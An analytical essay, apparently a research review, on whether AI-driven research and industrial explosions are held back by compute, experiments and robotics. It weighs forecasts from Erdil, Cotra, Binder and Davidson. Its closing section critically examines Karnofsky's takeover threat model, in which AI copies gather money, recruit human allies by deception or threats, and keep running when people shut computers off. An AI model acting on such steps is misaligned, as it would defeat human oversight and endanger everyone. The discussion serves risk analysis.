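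In April 2025 Erdil gave a low probability to this kind of explosion, partly for this reason. He put the chance at about 10% that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the world's stock of computing power no more than doubled. He had three arguments:

- An AI researcher's job is as messy as other office jobs, so AI will not take it over much sooner than it takes over remote work in general.
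- Research needs computing power and data as well as thought. If thought grew by many orders of magnitude and the others hardly grew, they would soon become the limit.
- Many of the most important software innovations help only at large scale. Software progress may therefore slow down when computing power stops growing.

The first argument looks weaker than it did in 2025 because AI now does 26% of Anthropic's research work, though that is still far from all of it. The other two arguments have held up better. Erdil called his arguments "not very strong" and thought an explosion was about as likely as not if they failed.

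Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, also treats the third argument as a crux. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, replies to it with a made-up example in which a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but four times as efficient in one that uses 100,000 times as much computation. He concedes that such innovations count against an intelligence explosion, but thinks the effect is small because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and the scale of training changes little in that time. He acknowledges that this is a guess about what companies do in private and asks them to publish the data.

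Work at Anthropic provides a partial test. A team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there between August and October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. The speed-up could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

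In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must have become. She notes that a model's ability depends on both its training computation and its algorithms, so for overall progress to double without extra chips, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. Discovering algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Because the easy ideas have already been found, Cotra puts today's figure at perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

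On these figures, researchers who work ten times as fast produce only twice the progress. Cotra's formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between thinking and experiments. If the true elasticity is lower, progress has a ceiling until the company gets more chips, as output did in the economists' model.

Something other than AI assistance may explain the doubling. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. Nobody credited AI coding agents with that speed-up, because they were not good enough then. Anthropic's speed-up came in late 2025 and looks similar, so it could be the same one-off gain arriving later. METR's team has seen evidence that might rule this out, but outsiders cannot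 check it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that were the best in the world at the time. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability because the company had improved the later stages.

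Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with his figure of 10<sup>26</sup>, which covers the training of a finished model and leaves out the experiments that showed how to train it. A final run that uses little compute can follow a long series of trials that used a lot, so the figure does not settle the matter in favour of algorithms or show how far research could go on a fixed stock of chips. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that "most" allows for the very strongest Claude models to have used more than 10<sup>26</sup>.

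People who expect an intelligence explosion also think chips will set its pace. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control*, Anthropic argues that once models can fully improve themselves, progress will depend almost entirely on the computing power available. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies limit the share of their computing power used to make models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Erdil disagrees with them about how much acceleration can happen before chips run short.

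### Who knows about these limits

Chip supply is already a limit in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated from satellite images of cooling equipment and chip sales estimates that Huawei has installed about 113,000 of its own AI chips at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Their combined computing power equals that of roughly 81,000 Nvidia H100s (plausible range 36,000 to 141,000). Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

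Cottier and Bye blame American export controls, which have left Huawei's chips behind Nvidia's in both performance and efficiency. Energy is not the obstacle, since China has plenty of it. Comparing two sites could mislead if China spread its chips more widely, but the national totals are similarly unequal. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Yet the best Chinese models are only some months behind the American ones, a smaller gap than the shortage of chips would suggest, and one reason may be that following a leader takes fewer experiments than leading.

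The number of chips a country can make or buy depends on manufacturing equipment, trade rules and capital, and has little to do with robot hands. Chip factories already rely on specialised machines, because people cause contamination and are too imprecise for most of the work. Construction workers and electricians do build the factories and data centres, and robots that could replace them might eventually speed up the supply of chips. But that would be an explosion in hardware, which the software loop is supposed to work without. On whether the loop will stall, a chip engineer or an economist who has studied how AI companies divide their budgets is therefore a better first source than a roboticist.

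Training time also limits how much research can speed up. The largest training runs can take three months or more, however quickly AI researchers come up with new ideas. Companies can avoid some of the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

Data is the one shortage roboticists know first-hand. Text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress beyond 2028, according to research that Chan and colleagues cite. In mathematics and programming, companies have got around this by having models learn from their own successful attempts, but doing the same in robotics is much more expensive.

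AI research is closer to programming, since an AI agent can change a training method, run it and measure the result. That should help AI keep improving AI. But the resulting systems may be superb at designing AI and still mediocre at anything people can learn only by slow trial and error in the world. A roboticist's experience of learning from scarce physical data could then help forecast what an intelligence explosion would produce, but not whether it would happen.

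### A vaccine from design to approval

Experimental science depends much more on the physical world. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows how the time is spent when money is plentiful and everyone is in a hurry. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December, 342 days later. The table divides those days using the dates Moderna and the US government announced.

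| Step | Days | Could faster thinking have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 2 | Yes, but there was almost nothing left to save |
| Making and checking the first batch | 42 | A little, through better planning |
| Getting permission and preparing the first injection | 21 | Partly, since much of it was paperwork |
| Early trials of safety and dose | 133 | Partly, through better trial design and quicker analysis |
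| Large trial with about 30,000 volunteers | 126 | Hardly |
| FDA review | 18 | Partly |

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, describes the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If thinking takes up a fraction *p* of a project's time and AI makes the thinking *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Instant design would have saved two of the 342 days. If AI had also made the permission stage and the final review instant, the total saving would have been 41 days, or 12%. A project that is 90% thinking can become up to ten times faster.

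*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) also argues that even if an AI could design a perfect drug in seconds, the clinical trials would still take years. It applies an adapted form of Amdahl's law to the human judgement that AI-assisted work still needs, and counts laboratory work and clinical trials as a further delay.

The vaccine's large trial was slow mainly because volunteers needed two injections 28 days apart, and enough of them then had to catch the disease before statisticians could compare the vaccine with a placebo. A dexterous robot could have given the injections but could not have sped up the volunteers' immune responses. Rules can also add delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the FDA's advisory meeting on the rival Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine came almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly in part because the agency must give the public at least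 15 days' notice of such meetings.

This was a real physical bottleneck, but only a small part of it involved manual work. An economist who expects biology to hold back growth could therefore be right even if robots improved tomorrow. If Brooks is right about robot hands, their limitations may still add little to the delay.

The vaccine is unusual in two ways that make thinking look less valuable than it is. Its designers could finish in two days only because scientists had spent years studying related viruses, and AI might have shortened some of that work. It also succeeded at the first attempt, whereas roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If better reasoning about biology raised the success rate from one in ten to one in two, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs, even if each trial took just as long.

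### Amodei and Kelly on the limits of thinking

Amodei builds much of his forecast for biology on gains of this kind. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics and applies it to intelligence. A farm with plenty of workers but little land gains little from another worker, and a very clever AI likewise gains little from more intelligence if something else is holding it back. He lists several possible limits. Cells and animals respond at their own speed, the necessary data may not exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and human habits slow things down.

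He still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. One of his reasons is that a few discoveries account for much of the progress in biology, and scientists could have made many of them years earlier. Researchers had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took about another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Such a delay seems to come from a shortage of good ideas rather than of laboratory equipment.

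Amodei also thinks that intelligent systems find ways around obstacles over time, for instance by replacing a slow animal test with a cell test. He thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs have only a small effect, and detecting a small effect takes many patients and a long time. A drug with a large effect can go through faster, and he cites the COVID vaccines as an example.

In his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, disputed the idea that an AI smarter than humans would cure ageing soon after it was switched on. He argued that thought alone cannot reveal how cells age, because nobody has the necessary information yet. Someone has to get it by running experiments on living things, which cannot be hurried. Simulations help, but scientists need experiments to build and test them. Kelly concluded that useful AI would have to be embodied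 in the world, and that the speed of physical processes would often limit its progress.

Kelly's argument does not cover mathematics, where AI has since proved major theorems without experiments. Kelly is right that thought alone is not enough in biology, but Amodei agrees, which is one reason he forecasts years rather than weeks. They disagree about how many experiments a brilliant biologist could avoid. Kelly gives no figure, and Amodei bases his on his reading of a few famous discoveries. Comparing how often AI-chosen and conventionally chosen drugs succeed in large trials would provide better evidence.

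An AI that needs an experiment done can ask a person to do it or send instructions to a machine built for the purpose, and Amodei mentions both. Science therefore doesn't have to wait for humanoid robots, though Kelly's word "embodied" could suggest that it does.

### Hands in the laboratory

The first option works only if the person has the skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some had help from mid-2025 AI models, and the others had only the internet. About 5% of those with AI help and 7% of those without it completed the core set of tasks, a difference well within chance.

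With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the models are now well over a year old. The trial still shows that good answers did not quickly turn beginners into competent technicians. It is weaker evidence about what AI could do for trained technicians, who already have the manual skills and may lack good ideas.

Machines can also do the physical lab work. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering*, connected AI models to an automated laboratory at the University of Illinois. The models proposed changes to an enzyme, and the machines made and tested the altered versions, then returned the results for the next round. After four rounds in four weeks, one enzyme's activity under the target conditions had risen about 26-fold and another's about 16-fold. The laboratory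 had made fewer than 500 versions of each, so the AI's choice of which versions to try mattered at least as much as the number of trials.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a similar but larger project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed experiments on making proteins without living cells, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory carried them out. Over six rounds, the companies tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients and cut the cost of making the only protein they tested by 40% compared with the best earlier result. People still had to handle the ingredients and help improve the procedures.

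Neither laboratory needed anything like a human hand. Much of the work was moving measured amounts of liquid between plastic plates with wells in fixed positions. A machine can do that with a row of pipettes on a rail, without recognising unfamiliar objects or judging how hard to squeeze them. Warehouse robots also benefit from predictable layouts. Brooks's forecast that deployable robot hands will still be poor in 2036 is therefore very weak evidence about how many enzymes an automated laboratory will be able to test by then.

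Not all laboratory work can be done on a plate that a machine handles. Operating on a mouse, dissecting a plant or repairing a jammed instrument involves soft, varied or unexpected objects, and people do most of this work. A roboticist who has spent years automating laboratories could help a forecaster by identifying which experiments would fit on a plate and which would still need a technician. Cells on the plate would still need their usual time to grow.

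## Would AI that can do all remote work soon run robots?

Brooks estimates, from watching people do research, that a research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Much of a robotics researcher's job is remote work, such as writing control software, designing parts and running simulations. AI that could do all remote work could take over that part of the job, and perhaps steer the robots as well. Some forecasters therefore think that roboticists' predicted dates will no longer apply once such an AI exists.

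Suppose a roboticist gives a 10% chance that capable general-purpose robots will be on sale by 2036, assuming that people, not AI, do the research. A forecaster thinks there is an even chance that AI will do all remote work by 2032, and that if it does, capable robots have a 50% chance of following by 2036. Her overall probability is 30%, which is half of 50% plus half of 10%. She accepts the roboticist's figure, but only for futures in which the AI doesn't arrive by 2032. She also needs a good estimate of how quickly robots would follow the AI, and a roboticist may know something about that too.

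Brooks made his latest forecasts knowing what language models can do. He expects AI to spread slowly, which is a reason to doubt the forecaster's date of 2032 but not an estimate of what would happen to robots if she is right.

### The argument that only control is missing

Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives the most detailed case that robots would follow quickly. Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do the cognitive work people do, but he assumes no superintelligence and no other new technology. His argument has five steps:

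1. Machines that people steer from a distance already do skilled physical work. Remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and others build structures under water or perform surgery.
2. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. They could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance, at great cost.
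3. The missing part is therefore competent control.
4. An AI that can do every remote job could supply it, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already call for spatial reasoning, real-time control and a grasp of how objects move.
5. Robots would be cheap enough for companies to buy in huge numbers.

The fourth step is nearly true by definition. Steering a robot from another building is a job that people do through a computer, so AI that can do *all* remote work can do that job as well as they can. But a forecaster who predicts that AI will do all remote work by 2032 may be thinking of accountants and programmers. AI could replace all of them and still control robots poorly, because neither job requires quick reactions to moving objects.

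Binder partly acknowledges a weakness in the first step. He notes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present. That was partly because the operator had to be paid, a cost AI would remove. But if the machines were also slow and awkward to use, AI would have the same problem.

He estimates that a $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour labour around the clock would do $5,040 worth of work a week and so pay for itself in six weeks. This leaves out repairs and electricity, and $30,000 is what Binder thinks a humanoid would cost if factories made as many of them as cars. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes a price of $100,000 and still gets a payback time of less than six months. Speed matters as much as price, and the robots that passed Holson's household tests mostly took four to ten times as long as a person. At a fifth of human speed, a $100,000 robot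 would need almost two years to pay for itself. Many companies would still consider that a decent investment if the robot lasted that long.

### Control problems and hardware problems

Newman's list of obstacles is a good check on the third step. One way to sort the obstacles is by whether they would remain if a skilled person were steering the robot. Newman did not sort them this way, and the answers below are rough judgements.

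| Obstacle | Would a skilled remote operator still have it? | Mainly a problem of |
|---|---|---|
| Picking out one object in a crowded scene | Rarely, with good cameras | Control |
| Changing the plan when a bolt is stuck or a child runs into the kitchen | No | Control |
| Knowing where supplies are kept, or how much help a patient needs | Only until somebody explains | Control |
| Lack of training data | No, people learn a new machine with little practice | Control |
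| Reacting in time when something soft or floppy shifts | Often, because of signal delay and poor touch | Both |
| Touch sensors that survive heavy use | Yes | Hardware |
| A hand that is flexible, strong, sensitive and durable all at once | Yes | Hardware |
| Carrying heavy loads and working long hours on a battery | Yes, though wheels help | Hardware |

Half of the items on the list look like control problems, which supports Binder's view. Scientific American also supports it, attributing the rarity of general-purpose robots to machines' lack of physical intuition rather than to a lack of hardware. Newman himself thinks controlling a hand may be as hard as building one.

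AI could help with the hardware too, but more slowly. It might propose a hundred designs for a tougher touch sensor in an afternoon. Someone would then have to build them, fit them to robots and test them until they wore out.

Binder thinks robots can do without most of this hardware. He considers robot hands "already fairly good", and points out that amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid, cable-operated fingers with no sense of touch. (Many of these amputees have another hand to help.) Factory work requires dexterity today because people designed factories for workers with hands. A robot doesn't have to grip a power tool and squeeze its trigger if engineers bolt the tool to its arm.

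Brooks calls the same hands "pathetic", but he and Binder are mostly talking about different jobs. Brooks's firmest predictions are about cluttered homes, elderly people and parcels on doorsteps. Binder's robots would work in factories, mines and building sites, many of which are laid out for machines. Binder says his estimate doesn't depend on whether AI can replace babysitters. So Brooks could be right about homes without refuting Binder, although building sites and repair work are messy enough that better hands would matter there.

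### Tests of language models directing robots

In August 2025 Anthropic tested whether its AI, Claude, could help people who knew little about robots to program one. *Project Fetch* (2025) describes how the company randomly divided eight of its researchers into two teams of four and gave each team a four-legged robot. One team could use Claude, while the other had only the internet. Over one day, each team had to make its robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's handheld controller, then by steering it with a program the team had written, and finally with nobody steering.

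The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed some wrong information online and gave up on the easiest method until the organisers gave it a hint. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude also told its robot to walk at one metre a second for five seconds, which was far enough to reach the other team's table.

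Claude could not do these tasks alone in 2025. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026) describes three attempts at them by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working without a team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved commands, but gave no other help.

| | Without Claude (2025) | With Claude (2025) | Claude Opus 4.7 alone (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
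| Time for the four tasks that both human teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

The model still could not fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball, in position to knock it home, but controlled the push badly. People holding the controller had managed this after some practice, by watching where the ball went and correcting the next push. The robot's body was therefore good enough and the model lacked control, as Binder's argument would predict. But the model had already become about nineteen times as fast as the team that had Claude at the computer tasks, while still failing at the part that most resembled physical work. A researcher with more robotics experience programmed the robot to fetch by itself. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do so too, given more time and supporting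 software.

The test was small, with only two teams, and the human times include learning to use an unfamiliar machine. The four tasks were mostly ordinary programming, and none involved writing the low-level software that moves each joint, which came with the robot. The result shows that language models have become very good at setting up a robot that already has software for walking.

Anthropic did not train its models specially for robots, so the improvement between the two tests came from general progress, and it is reasonable to expect more. It is harder to say how much the pushing will improve, because three failed attempts by one model are too few to show a trend.

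### The people behind driverless cars

Driverless cars are a natural experiment on Binder's third step because the hardware was ready. Any licensed driver could already make a car do everything a taxi must do. The main thing missing was a way to control the car without a driver, and engineers took many years to develop one.

They have not supplied all of it. Brooks counts three crews behind Waymo's cars. Customer agents take calls from passengers. A second group can send a car instructions, such as to turn left instead of right. The third group are gig workers who sign up through an app called Honk and go out to shut doors that passengers left open. Brooks adds that food-delivery robots involve at least three people per delivery: one who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator in case of trouble.

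Brooks is right to warn that the machines don't work alone, but the first two Waymo crews do remote work. An AI that could do all remote work would by definition replace them, along with the operator watching the delivery robot. Only a small amount of physical help would remain, and it doesn't always require a dexterous robot. For example, a motor that closes the door would replace the Honk workers.

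The slow spread of driverless cars is a better argument for his side. Waymo withdrew its cars from motorways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and on 4 July its cars blocked traffic for hours across northern San Francisco as crowds came to see the fireworks. A car that drives almost competently can still cause enough trouble to slow its own adoption, and so could a half-tonne machine on a building site.

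### AI as the robot's engineer

AI could also speed up robotics without controlling the robots itself. *I changed my mind about world models* (Lorica, 2026) describes a large class of jobs in warehouses, factories and food processing where the workspace stays the same but the objects vary, such as cables that bend differently every time. Companies could automate more of these jobs today, but each one needs engineers to combine software for seeing, grasping, planning and recovering from mistakes. Lorica asks what would happen if AI did this engineering.

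Researchers have started using coding agents to train robots in simulation. O'Shei (2026), in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, discusses work by Kaiyuan Chen, Shuangyu Xie and their collaborators in which the agents build a simulated world, decide how to score success and let a simulated robot practise there, so no person has to demonstrate the task. If an arm fails to drop a syringe into a disposal box, the agent can change the shape of the box or the scoring and try again. This approach is meant to ease the shortage of training data. Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, goes further and expects robot learning to develop as language models did, with large-scale training on demonstrations followed by practice in simulation.

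O'Shei points out that a robot trained in simulation learns the simulation's assumptions, but a real arm has friction, loose gears and noisy sensors, so somebody still has to test what the robot learned on a real machine.

Testing robots in the real world is slow, but perhaps not as slow as the history of robotics suggests. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brooks holds that a robot technology needs at least ten years after the first laboratory demonstrations to work 99.9% of the time, and another ten years for each additional nine, such as the step to 99.99%. Testing alone cannot explain these ten-year periods. To be 95% sure that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. If each attempt takes five minutes, one robot can finish in about ten days. Testing for 99.99% takes ten times as many attempts, which would take a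 hundred robots about a day.

Most of the ten years must therefore go to other things, such as working out why robots fail, redesigning them, cutting costs and encountering situations nobody thought of. AI that did the engineering could greatly shorten the first two. Engineers have to wait for unforeseen situations like the power cut in San Francisco, although they can simulate such situations once somebody has thought of them. Brooks's rule summarizes human engineers' record well, but it would probably overstate the delay if AI did the engineering. Nobody has the data to say by how much.

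### How fast robots could build more robots

Binder's larger claim is that AI would set off an *industrial explosion*, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories at an accelerating pace. He estimates its speed with *input-output analysis*, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

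An imaginary economy with only two industries, steel and machines, shows how the method works. AI has replaced all the workers, and iron ore is free. The table for this economy has two entries:

- One machine, working for a year, makes four tonnes of steel.
- One machine, working for a year with four tonnes of steel, makes two new machines.

Each new machine therefore takes one year of machine time, half to produce its two tonnes of steel and half to build it. If half the machines make steel and half make machines, the number of machines doubles every year. If each machine needed a human worker, growth would stop when the workers ran out.

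The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate this maximum rate for any number of industries. Binder applied von Neumann's method to the US government's 2017 tables for 402 industries, adding the robots and chips needed to replace workers, and found that physical output could double roughly every year. The United States grows far more slowly now because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces. Most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because there are too few workers to staff many extra factories.

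His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, shows how the estimate changes as he adds complications. Its growth rates correspond to these doubling times.

| What the calculation includes | Factories run as they do now | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Plus the cost of robots and chips | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1 year |
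| Plus delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Plus some consumption by people | 3 years | 2.2 years |

So "roughly every year" assumes an economy that reinvests everything. But even the slowest figure means growth of about 26% a year, and all the figures assume 2017 production methods. In the third part of the series, Binder lets those methods change and gets doubling times of four to eight months.

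### The first doubling

These rates apply only to an economy with the right mix of industries. Machinery makes up 1.1% of US output today but would make up 17% of the output of Binder's fastest-growing economy. To see why this matters, suppose the two-industry example starts with 100 machines that cannot change industry, of which 90 make steel (most of which consumers buy) and only ten make machines.

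| Start of year | Machines making steel | Machines making machines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| 4 | 180 | 180 | 360 |
| 5 | 360 | 360 | 720 |

The total takes more than two years to double for the first time and then doubles every year. Steel output doesn't rise until the fourth year. The example unrealistically leaves consumers with no steel in the third year, whereas Binder's model keeps consumption from falling below its present level.

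Binder expects the real economy to behave similarly, with overall production taking several years to double. In the second part of the series he uses energy output to measure the economy's size, because everything needs energy and power stations are slow to build. Energy output takes about four to five years to double under his most plausible assumptions. With half of output reinvested and a half-year construction delay, the second doubling takes only another 2.3 years. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year if factories run day and night.

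Binder's four or five years start once the research needed to create AI and robotic workers is complete, an assumption he stated in reply to a reader of the first part. That could be later than the day AI masters remote work. The series mentions that current robots have weak dexterity but says advanced AI could solve this straightforwardly. The dispute with roboticists is entirely about that step, and the data on 402 industries provide no evidence on it. A forecaster who thinks AI would take five years to produce a reliable factory robot should add those five years to Binder's four or five, minus any time saved by factories that companies build in the meantime.

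### People working under AI direction

Tom Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect physical production to speed up before the robots are ready. They divide the explosion into three stages:

1. **AI-directed human labour.** People do the physical work while AI tells them what to do, step by step.
2. **Autonomous robot factories.** Robots and other machines do all the work, including making more of themselves.
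3. **Nanotechnology.** Microscopic machines build things, and multiply faster because small objects take less time to make.

In the first stage, workers would carry phones or other sensors so that AI could watch and advise them, and AI would also plan the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They get there by multiplying a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office workers who move to manual jobs. (The exact product is 12.)

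The tenfold figure is probably too high. The best firms are productive partly because they hire the best workers, so multiplying the first two factors counts some of the gain twice. The third factor is also high, since moving every remote worker into a manual job would add only about 54% to manual labour. But even a threefold gain would matter, because it would triple the economists' ceiling on output without any new robots.

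Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, described an extreme version to Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours in September 2025. He imagines companies hiring millions of people who know nothing about construction to build factories in special economic zones, while a superintelligence watches through their phones and tells them which part goes where. He called such a worker a kind of "moist robot". He expects superintelligence to learn to control real robots very quickly, and thinks it would be harder to make enough of them, perhaps by converting car factories.

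Phone coaching is harder than it sounds. The laboratory trial with novices gives little evidence that it works, though the models there were far from superintelligent and did not coach every movement. Plumbing and welding depend partly on manual skill, and exact instructions will not give a beginner a steady hand. Coaching should work best for jobs that consist of many simple steps, such as assembling shelves or laying out cables.

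Davidson and Hadshar expect the physical explosion to begin later than the cognitive one. Physical jobs are more varied than AI research, and companies have much less data on how people do them. They also expect the physical explosion to be slower at first. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as training ends, but would need years to make millions of robots.

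Their estimate of how fast robots could first double in number is close to Binder's. American manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment, which suggests a doubling time of two years, and cheap AI management might halve that. They call their work a rough note, and its estimates are inconsistent, with about a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. For the third stage, they extrapolate from falling production costs and get doubling times of a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the assumptions. They use animals as a comparison instead. Fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks, which shows that fast copying is physically possible but is little help in predicting when anyone could build machines that do it.

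### Where roboticists' figures would change the estimate

Binder writes that robots and chips could cost ten times as much without much effect on growth, but in his technical tables a tenfold increase lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years if factories run as they do now. A roboticist who thinks that robots will cost $300,000, or that a $30,000 robot will do a tenth as much work as Binder assumes, should therefore still expect explosive growth, but at a slower rate.

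It matters much more if robots cannot do some of the work at all. Binder considers the case in which people must still handle one task in 20. Workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. If people must still do one task in three, production can only triple. Roboticists who have installed machines in factories and on building sites can say which tasks they could not automate, and whether a better program or a better gripper would have helped. Researchers could settle many of the doubtful cases by having a skilled operator steer the robot through the task and recording how long it takes and what breaks.

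People who build factories are better experts on construction times than roboticists are. Tesla completed its Shanghai plant in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years, and some specialised equipment takes over a year to arrive. In Binder's model of the build-out, realistic delays lengthen the first doubling of energy output from 2.4 years to about four, even with factories running day and night.

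A reader of the first part suggested that advanced chips might be the real bottleneck. Binder doubted it because chips are a small part of the equipment the economy needs, but he admitted that he had not looked into it closely and that a larger industry could hide a bottleneck. Robot hands could be a hidden bottleneck of this kind. No large humanoid industry existed in 2017, so he had to describe one as a mixture of 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. That may be a fair guess at what a robot would cost to make, but it leaves out durable, sensitive fingertips, which nobody yet knows how to manufacture.

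## Could AI gain power without robots?

Cotra leaves open the possibility that AI could gain power over people before anyone builds Binder's robots. People already run the world's power stations, laboratories and armies. If AI could get enough of them to help through persuasion, payment or trickery, or take control of machines people already use, it might not need robots. If it does need them, a forecaster who worries about AI takeover should follow robotics closely. The dispute is about what AI could do, and most of the writers involved set aside whether it would try.

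### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, whose definition of transformative AI leaves room for systems without hands, made the case in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog. By "defeat" he means that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everybody. He assumes for the sake of argument that many AI systems are working together towards this, and reasons roughly as follows:

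1. A company develops an AI that can do anything a person can do when working remotely. It has no body and is no cleverer than a capable human.
2. Training the AI takes far more computation than running it. The computing power that trained it could therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each.
3. The copies earn money and spend it on more computers, which run more copies. Their research also makes each copy cheaper to run.
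4. They win human allies, by promises, deception or threats, and they operate robots and military equipment remotely.
5. A population that rivals humanity in numbers and skill, and acts together, can gather enough resources to overpower it.

Karnofsky also imagines a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we would be worried about them, and that we should therefore also worry about a large population of AIs without bodies.

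The number of copies in step 2 is the computation used in training divided by the computation one copy uses in a year. Suppose a copy uses 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, or about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> a year. If training took 10<sup>30</sup> operations, that much computation could run about 300 million copies for a year. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, according to Kaplan. That would be enough to run at most about 30,000 copies for a year.

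This way of counting therefore gives a smaller population when training takes less computing power. But AI companies own many more chips than a single training run needs, so counting all their chips is better. Chan and colleagues did this when they estimated that OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers. That is well short of several hundred million, but the AIs would still be formidable opponents if they were as capable as Karnofsky assumes.

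Karnofsky agrees that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching computers off, but he expects the AIs to find somewhere safe to run, largely with the help of human allies. He also expects companies to have put AI to work throughout the economy by then, possibly in charge of many robots and weapons. A sceptical roboticist could reasonably doubt that AI would have many robots to control. Karnofsky says his argument doesn't strictly need robots, but without them it relies much more on the human allies.

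Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system could overpower the rest. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if the AIs side with each other against people. That is true, but he assumes they would. If they don't, the hundreds of millions of copies might mostly work for different owners, and some would guard against the others.

The comparison with another planet is good evidence that something without a body could do harm, but weaker evidence that the AIs would win. The people on the other planet would need someone on Earth to carry out every physical step, and the comparison gives no reason to think they would find enough willing helpers.

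### Bostrom and Ord

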